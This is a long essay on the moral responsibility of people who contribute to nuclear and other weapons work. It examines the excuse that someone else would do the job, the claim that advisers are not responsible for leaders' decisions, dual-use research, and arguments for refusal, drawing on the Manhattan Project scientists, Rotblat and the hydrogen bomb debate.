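The chemist who refuses will presumably do other work, and the value of that work counts in favor of refusing. Glover pointed out that the other applicants may not care whether their research is useful. A chemist who does care can look for a project that helps people, while a replacement who lost the weapons post might not.

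Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised the simple comparison between a person and his replacement because it ignores the job the replacement leaves, which someone else then fills, and so on down a chain. If George's rival comes from a vaccine laboratory, George's refusal may reduce vaccine research. If the rival comes from another weapons project, George's refusal weakens that project instead. This matters most where talent is scarce. Suppose a country has a hundred people who can design warheads and enough work for all of them. When one leaves, another may fill his post within days, but the country now has ninety-nine designers, and the least urgent job goes undone. His own post is almost certain to be filled, but the weapons programme as a whole is much less likely to replace him.

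A refusal can also influence other people. Glover argued that colleagues may think better of such work if they see a respected chemist take the job, and worse of it if he turns it down on principle. Refusing also lets him campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He admitted that the effect is usually small, because most people do not have Bertrand Russell's audience.

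Such effects can reinforce themselves. If four other people could do a job and each has a one-half probability of accepting it, the chance that at least one accepts is 94 percent. If opinion in the profession shifts and each probability falls to one quarter, the chance drops to 68 percent. With a replacement who is 0.8 times as productive, this shift raises the share of the contribution that a refusal removes from 25 percent to 45 percent. Each refusal increases the effect of the next, and the work stops if the original candidate and all four others refuse.

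No candidate for a weapons job can keep it unfilled alone if others are willing to take it. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre quotes a Wall Street veteran who thought that the people who turned mortgages into securities had together done more harm than all their earnings could repair. Many of them could no doubt have said that someone else would have done their job. One response is to have each person ask what would happen if everybody acted as he does. Glover thought that this question either adds nothing or gives bad advice. If "acting as he does" means taking a job that someone equally good would otherwise take, everyone could do that without making things worse. If the question ignores how other people will really behave, a state in a balance of terror could conclude that it should disarm alone, and its rivals might then destroy it. Candidates for a weapons job can, however, talk to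 one another before they answer, because a promise by the others to refuse makes it less likely that someone else will take the job.

Glover also considered what the job would do to George. A chemist who takes it to slow the research has to work badly enough to make a difference but not so badly that he gets sacked, and he has to lie about it for years. Glover doubted that people can confine such deceit to one part of their lives. But he conceded that these side effects do not always outweigh the reasons for taking the job. A scientist with a large family to feed, no influence and no other offer may find that everything except his principles favours accepting.

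### Do people use the excuse?

People in very different positions have said that if they didn't do something, others would. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then British foreign secretary, told Parliament that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries with fewer scruples would take over the trade. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, has consoled himself with the excuse that someone else would have done his work if he hadn't. Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide losses at the energy company Enron, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

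People may use this excuse only afterwards, so economists have tested whether it changes what they do. Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, most of them students, a choice between money and the life of a mouse. Of these, 124 decided alone. Each could take €10, in which case the experimenters gassed a healthy young mouse, or take nothing and let it live for about two more years. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest of their group chose. Each group had eight mice, and all eight died if even one member took the money. All the participants had watched a video of mice dying this way.

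A significantly larger share took the money in groups, although a member whose choice was pivotal would be killing eight mice instead of one. The less likely people thought it was that they were pivotal, the more likely they were to take the money. Every mouse in the group condition died. (The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would have gassed them all without the experiment. Participants learned this afterwards.)

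The death of every mouse is less damning than it sounds. In an earlier experiment by Falk and Szech, published in 2013, 45.9 percent of people deciding alone took €10 and let a mouse die. If people in groups of eight behaved the same way, all eight would refuse less than 1 percent of the time, so nearly all the mice would die because of the rule alone. A person who refused could expect to save the mice only about once in seventy tries. Giving up €10 for that chance would do much less good on average than giving it up to save one mouse for certain. Some of those who took the money in groups may have been making a reasonable calculation rather than an excuse.

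Falk and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation for children with cancer. In one version, participants decided in turn and could see earlier choices. Once one person had taken the money, almost everyone after them took it too. This version comes closest to the situation of someone who joins a weapons programme that is already running.

Markets are a harder test, because the price can tempt both buyer and seller. Andreas Ziegler, Giorgia Romagnoli and Theo Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 to UNICEF for measles vaccines. In one kind of market a trader could trade one unit, in another up to three, and in both a trader who held back usually reduced the total number of trades. In the third kind any trader could serve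 the whole market, so holding back did not reduce the total. In this third market, 83 percent tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and cancelled a donation, compared with 16 percent in the one-unit market and 32 percent in the three-unit market. The number of trades in the third market was about what one would expect from people who did not care about the vaccines at all.

The 83 percent figure is too high for that total to have come from only a few ruthless traders. The result was also the same when the experimenters grouped together only people whose concern for the donations was close to average. Traders traded more when they could see that people in earlier sessions had traded a lot. This is good evidence that believing oneself replaceable causes the behaviour, rather than only serving to justify it afterwards.

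Economists still disagree about whether markets themselves make people behave worse. In the 2013 experiment, 75.9 percent of people who bargained in a market let a mouse die for €10 or less, compared with 45.9 percent of those who decided alone. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2020) objected that the people deciding alone had chosen once, whereas the traders had bargained ten times and the analysis used the lowest price each had accepted. They ran both settings with one round and with ten, using 666 participants and donations for leprosy surgery in India. They reproduced the original difference but found that repetition, not the market, explained it. Ziegler and colleagues also repeated the individual choices and still found some effect of a one-unit market. The dispute does not affect Ziegler and colleagues' main result, which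 comes from comparing one market with another over the same number of rounds.

In Ziegler's study, 841 of 1,022 participants judged it socially inappropriate to take €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to UNICEF. Traders disapproved about equally of trading in all three markets, so those who traded in the third were breaking a standard they still accepted. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, compared choices in which another participant could take the selfish option with choices in which nobody else could. Their results were consistent with a clear social norm limiting the effect of the excuse. The 2017 version of the paper made the stronger claim that people did not use the excuse where a norm condemned the selfish act, but did where no norm existed. That is hard to reconcile with Ziegler's third market, where a norm existed and most people ignored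 it. One possible reason for the difference is that Ziegler's traders could watch one another breaking the norm.

In *Excuse My Behavior*, Alexander Danzer and Matthias Holzmann (2025) tested whether hearing the excuse changes what people choose. They asked 2,414 Germans to choose between cheaper and cleaner products, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. A random fifth of the participants received either the money they had saved or a matching cut in carbon emissions. Two groups read the same facts about the tickets, but one also read that if they did not take the flight, someone else might. In the preliminary results, that sentence made people choose the dirtier option more often, especially for travel and clothing, and think that such choices were more common and more acceptable. A sentence suggesting that the seat might otherwise go to waste had a larger effect.

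These studies involved small sums, and a cancelled vaccine is very different from a nuclear war. They make it likely that weapons workers also find the excuse persuasive, but they do not show how many took a job because of it. If Bartling and Özdemir are right about norms, the excuse should have been quite persuasive at RAND or in Omaha in 1961, where most people thought the work was acceptable and even necessary.

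### Is it a good excuse?

Even if most people could use the excuse that someone else would do the work, it is a good one only if it is true, and contributors are poorly placed to judge that. After trading in the markets where anyone could replace them, participants in Ziegler's experiment greatly underestimated how much the others cared about the donations. They took the many selfish trades they had seen as a sign that people were selfish, when much of that trading came from people using the same excuse as they were. An engineer in a full laboratory may make the same mistake. Some of his colleagues may be there only because they believe he would do the work if they left. If so, the chance of replacing them all is lower than any of them thinks.

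Even if it is true that someone else would do the work, that bears only on whether taking the job makes things worse. It does not show that the contributor has no part in what the job produces. On Kutz's account, people cannot defend their participation by saying it made no difference. Gardner would let George cite the keener chemist who would otherwise take the job, but only if keeping that man out was one of George's reasons for accepting.

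The excuse may justify George in taking the post, but it gives him no reason to work hard there. Any improvement he makes beyond what his rival would have made is his own doing, so he loses the excuse if he turns out to be the better chemist.

An officer on the target staff in Omaha could say with some truth that the Air Force would send another officer to draw the same circles on the same maps. His resignation would have saved few lives unless others had resigned too. A physicist with a rare idea for a smaller warhead could not say this about the years before someone else had the idea. Employers compete for such people because they are hard to replace, so a contributor who is proud of being indispensable should hesitate to claim that anyone could have done his job.

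## The argument that analysts advise and others decide

A physicist too skilled to replace can still say that deciding how to use his work was not his role. On this view, government leaders choose the ends, experts tell them what the available means can do, and the leaders are morally responsible for the choice.

The case for this division is democratic. Whether to risk a nuclear war for West Berlin depends on what matters most, and a physicist knows no more about that than a voter does. Voters can remove a president but not an analyst at RAND, so an expert who bends his work to fit his own morals takes the decision away from people who have to answer for it. A casualty modeller might inflate the number of deaths because he hated the war plan, or reduce it because he admired the plan, and a president who suspected this could not rely on any estimate.

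John Garnett, a British specialist in strategy, defended this division in the 1970s in *Strategic Studies and Its Assumptions*. He thought politicians should set goals and strategists should advise on whether a policy would work and what would follow from it. He also wanted the two groups to talk constantly, because a politician who ignores specialists may choose a goal without knowing its consequences.

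The leaders' democratic right to decide is a reason against secret sabotage, but not against open objection or resignation. A chemist who takes a weapons job in order to work slowly in secret undoes a decision his government thinks it has made, whereas someone who openly calls a plan wrong or resigns leaves the leaders free to go ahead.

### The atomic scientists in 1945

In the summer of 1945, the scientists who built the first atomic bomb argued about their role. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the physicist Arthur Compton reported this to the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, where James Franck and several colleagues then formed their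 own committee.

Ten days later, Franck, Hughes and colleagues wrote in *The Franck Report* (1945) that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on policy, but felt a duty to speak because they were among the few citizens who knew of a danger to everyone else. They wrote that scientists could once disclaim direct responsibility for how people used their discoveries, but that nuclear weapons were too dangerous for that.

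Most of their case was about consequences. They expected Soviet scientists to catch up within a few years, however well the Americans kept their secrets, so only an international agreement could protect American cities. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries distrust any American proposal for one. They suggested first exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The United States might still use the weapon against Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

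They also wrote that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone". A military censor changed this to a warning against relying on "considerations, merely, of military tactics", which removed the complaint about who was deciding. They had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, and he changed the figure to a thousand.

The Interim Committee had its own panel of four scientists: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, dated 16 June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported that scientists disagreed. The panel members themselves could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that they had "no claim to special competence" in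 political, social and military problems.

By then they had given advice on such a problem. Whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender depended on how Japanese leaders thought, and physicists had no special knowledge of that. If they weren't competent to advise against using the bomb, they weren't competent to recommend it either. According to OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, the Interim Committee agreed with them on 21 June and settled on a war plant surrounded by other buildings as the kind of target.

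Leo Szilard, who had helped start the bomb project and sat on Franck's committee, made a different argument in a new petition, which he said rested on "purely moral considerations" and left expediency aside (*Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, 1945). Officials could less easily dismiss this as amateur politics, since they had no special competence in morals either. In *Szilard Petition, cover letter* (1945), he compared scientists who stayed silent with Germans who had failed to protest their government's acts.

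The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July and has 70 signatures. The signers asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to consider the responsibility of a nation that set such a precedent. They ranged from Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, to research assistants and a technician. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed.

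The petition's signers told President Truman that the decision was his, so nobody could fairly accuse them of usurping a public choice. But according to a museum's page on the petition, neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Officials later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, thinks that officials used these lists to retaliate.

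In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) refused to sign Szilard's petition. He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He did not think anyone could outlaw a single weapon. He thought the best hope was to get rid of war, and that using the bomb in combat might help convince people that the next war would be fatal. He argued that he and his colleagues should not have a voice in the bomb's use just because they happened to have worked out "this dreadful thing". He believed that responsibility belonged to "the people as a whole", who first had to know the facts.

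In July 1945 the people as a whole did not know that the bomb existed, so they could not yet exercise the responsibility that Teller's own principle gave them, and a few officials exercised it for them. In the same letter, Teller denied scientists a say and recommended using the bomb in combat. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, dates the letter to 2 July, although another published copy has 4 July. He reports that Teller sent a copy to Oppenheimer with a note saying he thought they agreed on the main points.

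In memoirs written about fifty years later, Teller concluded that Szilard had been right about the scientists' special responsibility and Oppenheimer about their ignorance of politics. He also thought the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and told Truman. Wellerstein points out that the project's scientists put no technical effort into a bloodless use of the bomb, though they worked hard on making it deadlier. The panel therefore failed to think of a convincing demonstration partly because of what the scientists had chosen to study, and that choice limited the options leaders had.

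Experts who let leaders decide what their work is for also depend on those leaders to tell them when the purpose changes. According to Makhijani's *History and ethics of working on nuclear weapons*, a committee under Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, ruled out Germany as a target in May 1943. Bush did not consult or inform the scientists who were building the bomb, although their motive was to prevent Hitler from having the only one.

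In 1947 Oppenheimer said that physicists had felt a "particularly intimate responsibility" for suggesting, supporting and achieving atomic weapons (Crowley, 2004, *Scientists and War*). Scientists did suggest the bomb, proposing it to the government before the government asked for it. The British scientist Solly Zuckerman thought this was typical of nuclear weapons. He placed the technician, not the commander in the field, "at the heart of the arms race", in a passage that Joseph Rotblat, who left the bomb project, used in his Nobel lecture (quoted in Scientific American, *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists’ Moral and Ethical Responsibilities*).

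### Herman Kahn and his critics

After the Second World War, civilian strategists made a profession of advising on nuclear weapons. One of them, the RAND physicist Herman Kahn, published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. He compared wars that would kill from 2 million to 160 million Americans and estimated how long the economy would take to recover from each. James Newman called the book "a moral tract on mass murder" in his review for *Scientific American*.

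Kahn replied in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) that refusing to think about nuclear war would not prevent it. He gave the example of Victorian England, where people found forced prostitution too shocking to discuss and so let it continue. He argued that a war that kills 20 million people is a smaller disaster than one that kills 100 million, and that someone has to find out what makes the difference.

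Garnett thought Newman had missed the point, because nobody assumes that a doctor who studies cancer favours it, and a person can describe the rules of golf without playing. This is a good defence of research on nuclear war, but Kahn also recommended policies, including a large programme of civil defence. A strategist whose client may follow his advice does more than describe nuclear war. Garnett himself wrote that strategists had become "government advisers as well as government executives".

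The mathematician and game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that the strategists' calculations needed probabilities and values that nobody could measure for a nuclear war. Strategists had to supply their own, and their assumptions about the enemy could then look like findings. The political scientist Philip Green accused deterrence theorists of avoiding or misrepresenting the moral issue. In Garnett's summary, Green thought they had adopted the values of their employers and clients, including the belief that killing innocent people is sometimes justifiable. Garnett agreed that this was a moral position, whether or not it was a good one.

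Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar who advised the British government on arms control, answered the critics in *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968). He dismissed some of the attacks as scurrilous but thought others raised important questions. Garnett quotes his judgement that strategists as a class are neither more nor less sensitive to morality than other educated people in the West.

Bull defended strategists without calling them neutral. According to Hoffmann's *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations* (1986), he believed that no social scientist could conduct an inquiry free of values. He thought that whether a scholar should advise a government depended on the moral nature of that government and its objectives.

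Bull's answer defends strategists against the charge that all such advice is corrupt, but strategists who accept it can no longer excuse themselves by saying that others decide. An adviser who has to judge his government's objectives before he helps has taken on part of the decision. He also has to judge the particular plan. An analyst in 1961 could have thought the American government far better than the Soviet one and still objected to killing millions of Chinese people in a war that China had not joined.

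### How values enter a damage estimate

An analyst who fully accepts his government's aims still has to make choices that the government has not made for him. He has to choose which questions to ask. Ellsberg's first question to the Joint Chiefs, for example, was only about deaths in the Soviet Union and China. The analyst also has to choose how to measure damage, and a planner who measures it in floor space can meet his goal without counting any deaths.

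The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), stressed the choice of which errors to tolerate. Evidence rarely settles a question completely, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Let p be the probability that some effect is real, and suppose that wrongly ignoring it is k times as bad as wrongly including it. An analyst who wants to minimise the expected harm should include the effect when

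p > 1 / (1 + k)

If leaving out a real effect is as bad as including a false one, the analyst should include any effect that is more likely than not to be real. If leaving out a real effect is nine times as bad, he should include any effect with a probability above 10 percent. He can use physics to help estimate that probability, but not to decide how much worse one error is than the other.

Planners knew, for example, that fire destroyed cities. American bombers had burned much of Tokyo in 1945, and Hiroshima burned after the atomic bomb. But as Lynn Eden documented in *Whole World on Fire* (2004), planners left fire out of the official damage estimates for decades because it seemed to depend too much on the weather and on what a city contained.

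Eden attributed the omission more to organisational habits than to a wish to deceive. The Air Force had long concentrated on destroying particular installations with blast, so it paid for blast research and employed blast experts. Their work made blast steadily easier to predict, while fire remained as uncertain as before. The physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues later developed a method for predicting fire damage, but the military had still not adopted it in the early 1990s.

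Whether leaving out fire was cautious depended on who used the estimate. A target planner wants to be sure of destroying a factory, so counting on a fire that never spreads is the worse error for him. If wrongly omitting fire is a quarter as bad as wrongly including it (k = 1/4), he should ignore fire unless its probability is above 80 percent. For a president who asks how many people will die, an estimate that is too low is the worse error. If his k is nine, his threshold is 10 percent. With a 60 percent chance of a mass fire, the estimate should leave fire out for the planner but include it for the president, so it was a mistake to use the planner's standard to answer the president's question.

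The omission also affected the plan itself, because planners who counted only blast needed more or larger weapons to be confident of destroying a target. Those weapons would have killed more people, some of them in fires that the casualty estimates left out.

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had replied to an earlier version of Douglas's argument. He thought scientists could stay out of such value judgements by reporting probabilities and letting others decide what to do about them. Reporting probabilities would have been a great improvement here. Suppose blast and fallout would kill 100 million people, and fire would add between 10 and 60 million. An analyst who follows Jeffrey reports a range of 110 to 160 million. One who leaves out fire because it is uncertain reports 100 million, which he knows is too low.

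Jeffrey's method cannot remove every value judgement, because the analyst still chooses which effects to study and which model to trust, and no president has time to check every assumption. But an analyst who relies on leaders to decide should at least tell them what he has left out and whether the omissions make the total too high or too low.

### Discoveries that others put to use

Many researchers are much further from the decision than a damage modeller because their work is dual use, with both beneficial and destructive purposes. Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, criticises the view that scientists may investigate anything and that only engineers and politicians answer for how the findings are applied. He points out that after the Nazi experiments on prisoners, medical researchers gradually adopted rules to protect the people they study. Koepsell would extend the principles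 behind those rules to research that could harm humanity as a whole.

Douglas holds scientists to the same standards of recklessness and negligence as everyone else. A reckless person knowingly takes an unreasonable risk, while a negligent one fails to notice a risk that he should have noticed. By these standards, James Chadwick did nothing wrong when he discovered the neutron in 1932. Nobody could have built an atomic bomb without that knowledge, but he had no good reason to expect a weapon. A physicist working on fission in 1940 did have good reason to expect one. Franck and colleagues wrote that even Soviet scientists understood the implications of fission by then.

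Koepsell also proposes a duty of restraint, under which scientists should leave some things uninvestigated or at least unpublished. One of his cases is an Australian team that put a mouse gene into the mousepox virus and found that the altered virus could kill vaccinated mice. The team had been trying to make mice infertile, so they were not obviously negligent in doing the experiment. But they knew the result when they published it, and other scientists could see that the same method might work with smallpox. Publication could help someone make a weapon, but it could also warn vaccine developers.

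Researchers often defend such work by saying that someone will make the discovery eventually. Koepsell replies that this would justify any research at all. He proposes that scientists go ahead only if

L + P > R

where L is the likelihood that others will independently discover and use the dangerous thing, P is the potential benefit of investigating it now, and R is the risk, each scored out of 100. He applies this to ice-nine, a substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. He scores the risk at 100, the likelihood at 99 and the benefit at 0, so the research fails by one point. Research on smallpox, with scores of 90, 70 and 10, fails by ten.

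Adding L and P is a mistake because it puts ice-nine within a point of passing, even though discovering it first would protect nobody. Defensive research helps only if someone else would otherwise make the weapon and the research also produces a defence against it. Multiplying the two scores as percentages better reflects the need for both. The result is 0 for ice-nine and 7 percent for smallpox, so both fail by a wide margin, which fits Koepsell's conclusion better than his sum does.

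A scientist who withholds a result achieves little if a rival publishes it a month later. The philosopher Seumas Miller therefore treats preventing misuse as a joint responsibility of scientists, their institutions and governments. His approach suits a laboratory that can agree on publication rules, but it gives less guidance to a researcher whose institution wants the weapon.

Unlike a general-purpose discovery, a target list has one purpose and one intended user, so the planner who writes it needs no special foresight to know what harm it could do. Chadwick's discovery of the neutron led to power stations and cancer treatments as well as bombs, and many choices by other people came between him and Hiroshima. The planner is more responsible than Chadwick because he knew what the list was for, and because the people who received it had little left to decide except whether to attack. Causal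 importance can't explain the difference, since the neutron was more essential to nuclear war than any one list of targets.

Military funding makes some general research more like the planner's work. Better atomic clocks, for example, can improve both weapons navigation and civilian satellite positioning. A physicist whose grant application explains how a better clock would help a missile cannot later claim that this use was unforeseeable. According to Scientific American, the Defense Department received $17 billion for science and technology research in 2021, twice the budget of the National Science Foundation.

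### What engineering codes say about weapons

Professional codes give engineers little guidance on weapons. Fichtelberg (2006) examined the codes of several American engineering societies and arms companies. Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers promised to make decisions consistent with the safety, health and welfare of the public, and the National Society of Professional Engineers told its members to hold these "paramount". Neither society gave specific guidance on weapons. Lockheed Martin's code covered business practices but not how customers used the company's products.

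The word "public" leaves open the hardest question, which is whom it includes. An engineer who worked on the American bomber force could say that he was protecting the public at home. But the people in Finland and India whom fallout might have killed were also members of the public, and an engineer who counted them might have concluded that he was endangering the public.

Fichtelberg argues that engineers should follow the rules of just war, which soldiers already learn. He thinks they should consider which governments their company arms, as well as what kinds of weapons they design. He calls this a "second order responsibility", similar to that of an accessory to a crime. In his view, engineers cannot excuse themselves by citing their duty to an employer, just as soldiers cannot excuse themselves by saying they were following orders.

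He makes an exception for an engineer who designs "a perfectly normal weapon of war" that someone else turns against civilians. A rifle designer can use this defence, but it is much less help to someone who designs a bomb powerful enough to destroy a city.

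## The case for refusing the work

Some people think that certain work is wrong whatever its effects. They would object to George taking the job even if his replacement would be more productive, and to a planner's work even if his version of the plan would kill fewer people. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez took this view of the nuclear deterrent. John Forge, a philosopher of science in Sydney, takes a similar but slightly less strict view of all weapons design, including the "perfectly normal" weapons that Fichtelberg excused.

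### Forge's argument against designing weapons

Forge's main example is Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 rifle in 1946. Sixty years later Kalashnikov told The Times that it distressed him to see people use his gun to kill peaceful civilians, and that he calmed himself by remembering that he had invented it to protect his country. Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), thinks that a good original purpose is not enough. His argument has five steps:

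1. It is wrong to harm people without justification.
2. It is also wrong to knowingly provide the means to harm people, unless the harm is justified.
3. Weapons are means to harm, and people who design them know it.
4. A designer produces a plan, which others can use again long after the war that seemed to justify it.
5. The designer cannot control those later uses or know that they will be justified.

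The second step answers the researcher who says that nobody gets hurt in her laboratory. To support the fourth step, Forge points out that weapon designs survive after the weapons themselves have rusted. Enthusiasts still build the onager, a catapult that defenders used at the siege of Syracuse in 212 BC. Even weapons built for deterrence can later be used for other purposes. The United States had cruise missiles to deter the Warsaw Pact, and after the Cold War it rearmed them and fired them in the Gulf Wars.

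The last step is weak because not knowing that later uses will be justified is different from knowing that they won't be. Future defenders can use a rifle as well as future aggressors. Forge has to add that a designer must not take the risk, which brings him close to McMahan's principle. Suppose a new rifle saves 10,000 people in the war that prompted it and is afterwards used to kill 500 innocent people a year. After 20 years these deaths equal the lives saved, and a rifle design can last much longer than that, as the 80-year-old AK-47 shows. But if nine in ten of the later victims would have died from some other gun anyway, the design adds only 50 deaths a year, and these take 200 years to equal the lives saved. Forge's second step avoids this comparison, since it forbids providing the means whether or not someone else would have provided them.

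Forge argues that self-defence does not justify designing a weapon, because the design will remain after the threat has passed. He agrees that a researcher may be justified in harming an invader who is about to destroy her family and country. He also argues that working only on defensive weapons does not avoid the problem, because any weapon can serve an aggressor. President Reagan presented his missile shield of 1983 as a defence against a Soviet first strike, but to the Soviets it looked like a way to stop whatever missiles they had left after an American first strike. Precision bombs likewise spare a hospital only if the attacker wants to spare it.

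In 2007 Forge suggested that scientists should never do weapons research in peacetime, but might do it under an immediate threat of aggression if they kept the patents together, licensed the work only until the threat had passed, and had the remaining weapons destroyed. He admitted that this might be utopian. One reason is that, as he observed himself, people can copy a rifle from a finished example. He later became stricter. According to the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus's review of his later book, Forge holds that weapons research is neither permissible nor excusable.

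The argument applies better to a physicist who designs a warhead than to an officer who chooses its target. A new plan replaced SIOP-62 after about a year, so the target list did not outlast the conflict that produced it. Forge could still object to the list as a means of doing harm, but he would have to show that the intended harm was unjustified.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project under the sort of threat that Forge's exception covers. In February 1939, as a physicist in Poland, he found that splitting a uranium atom releases neutrons, and realised that a chain reaction might produce an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he tried to forget the idea because he did not think scientists should make such weapons, but worried that German scientists would have fewer scruples. He was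 already in England when Germany overran Poland that September, and late that year he began experiments in Liverpool to find out whether a bomb was feasible. He told himself that Britain needed one only to threaten retaliation, so that Hitler would never use his own.

Rotblat came to think this reasoning was foolish. In a passage that Miller (2005) quotes, he says that if Hitler had had a bomb, his last order from the bunker would probably have been to destroy London, whatever happened to Germany afterwards.

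Rotblat described his departure in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History excerpts as *Rotblat Account*. He arrived at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, early in 1944 and lodged with Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. One evening in March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, came to dinner and said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Writing 41 years later, Rotblat was not certain of the exact words, but he was sure of the meaning. He had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting the Germans, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally.

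He stayed for most of the year anyway. He could see how much effort the Americans were putting into the bomb, which made a German one unlikely, but he still feared that the Germans might find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had given up their project, and he asked to leave.

The head of intelligence at Los Alamos then produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, for reasons unrelated to the project. But the agents had also invented conversations, and the dates they gave allowed him to show that these were false. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. According to the New York Review of Books, security officials threatened to arrest him if he did.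 The agreed story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. A box containing all his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which his colleagues tested less than seven months later. Leaving could not undo what he had contributed in Liverpool and Los Alamos, which supports Forge's point that designers lose control of their work. His silence about his reasons mattered more. Glover had thought that a principled refusal might change what colleagues think of the work, but Rotblat's colleagues thought he was going home to be nearer his wife.

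Many of the other Manhattan Project scientists had also joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. From conversations before and after he left the project, Joseph Rotblat concluded that most of those who had qualms stayed because they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought that scientists with qualms were a minority, and that the rest were content to let others decide how to use their work.

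Rotblat's decision to leave the Manhattan Project was probably not self-indulgent, because it is hard to find anyone it harmed. If he had stayed, he could have signed Szilard's petition in July 1945, but Truman did not see the petition before Hiroshima. Leaving also freed Rotblat to move into medical physics, help found an association of British atomic scientists, and then help start the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. He shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995. But he wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently if the same situation arose again.

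### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and some American scientists and officials proposed responding with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. This bomb, which its designers called the super, would use an atomic explosion to fuse hydrogen nuclei, and adding fuel would increase its power with no known limit. The Atomic Energy Commission asked for the opinion of its scientific advisers, whose chairman was Oppenheimer.

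At the end of October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of the eight members present endorsed making that effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that such a bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They thought the danger to mankind far outweighed any military advantage, and that if the Soviets built and used one, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisals.

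The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, signed a separate, more strongly worded statement. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" because its destructiveness had no limit. They wanted the president to tell the world that starting to develop it would be wrong on fundamental ethical principles, and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and others would probably detect the test.

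Fermi and Rabi called the hydrogen bomb evil in any light, but their policy position was less absolute than that of the other six members. The majority wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally, while Fermi and Rabi wanted the commitment to depend on how the Soviet government responded. No one on the committee refused weapons work in general. In the same report, the committee recommended studying how to produce more bomb material and putting more effort into atomic weapons for the battlefield.

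*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) shows from the records that most of the leading scientists had already changed their minds at least once. Fermi supported research on the super during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, and urged work on it from early 1947 until the month he called it evil. The committee's opposition also depended partly on the bomb's technical prospects. In 1951 the laboratory found a much better design, and *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (Bethe, 1982) quotes testimony that if the committee had seen that design in 1949 it "would never have opposed the development". The moral objection should be stronger against a bomb that works, so the members who accepted the new design either had not held the objection absolutely or had given it up.

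### Why Fermi and Bethe worked on it

On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that the United States would try to build the hydrogen bomb. Some scientists refused to take part. Fermi worked on the bomb that summer, and he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found new problems in the existing design.

At Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing, Fermi said he had earlier thought that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (quoted in Polenberg (2002), in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He had also reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to build the bomb if the Soviets did. On this reading, he had wanted both countries to give up the bomb together and saw little reason to abstain alone once that chance had gone. This position is coherent but hard to reconcile with calling the bomb evil in any light.

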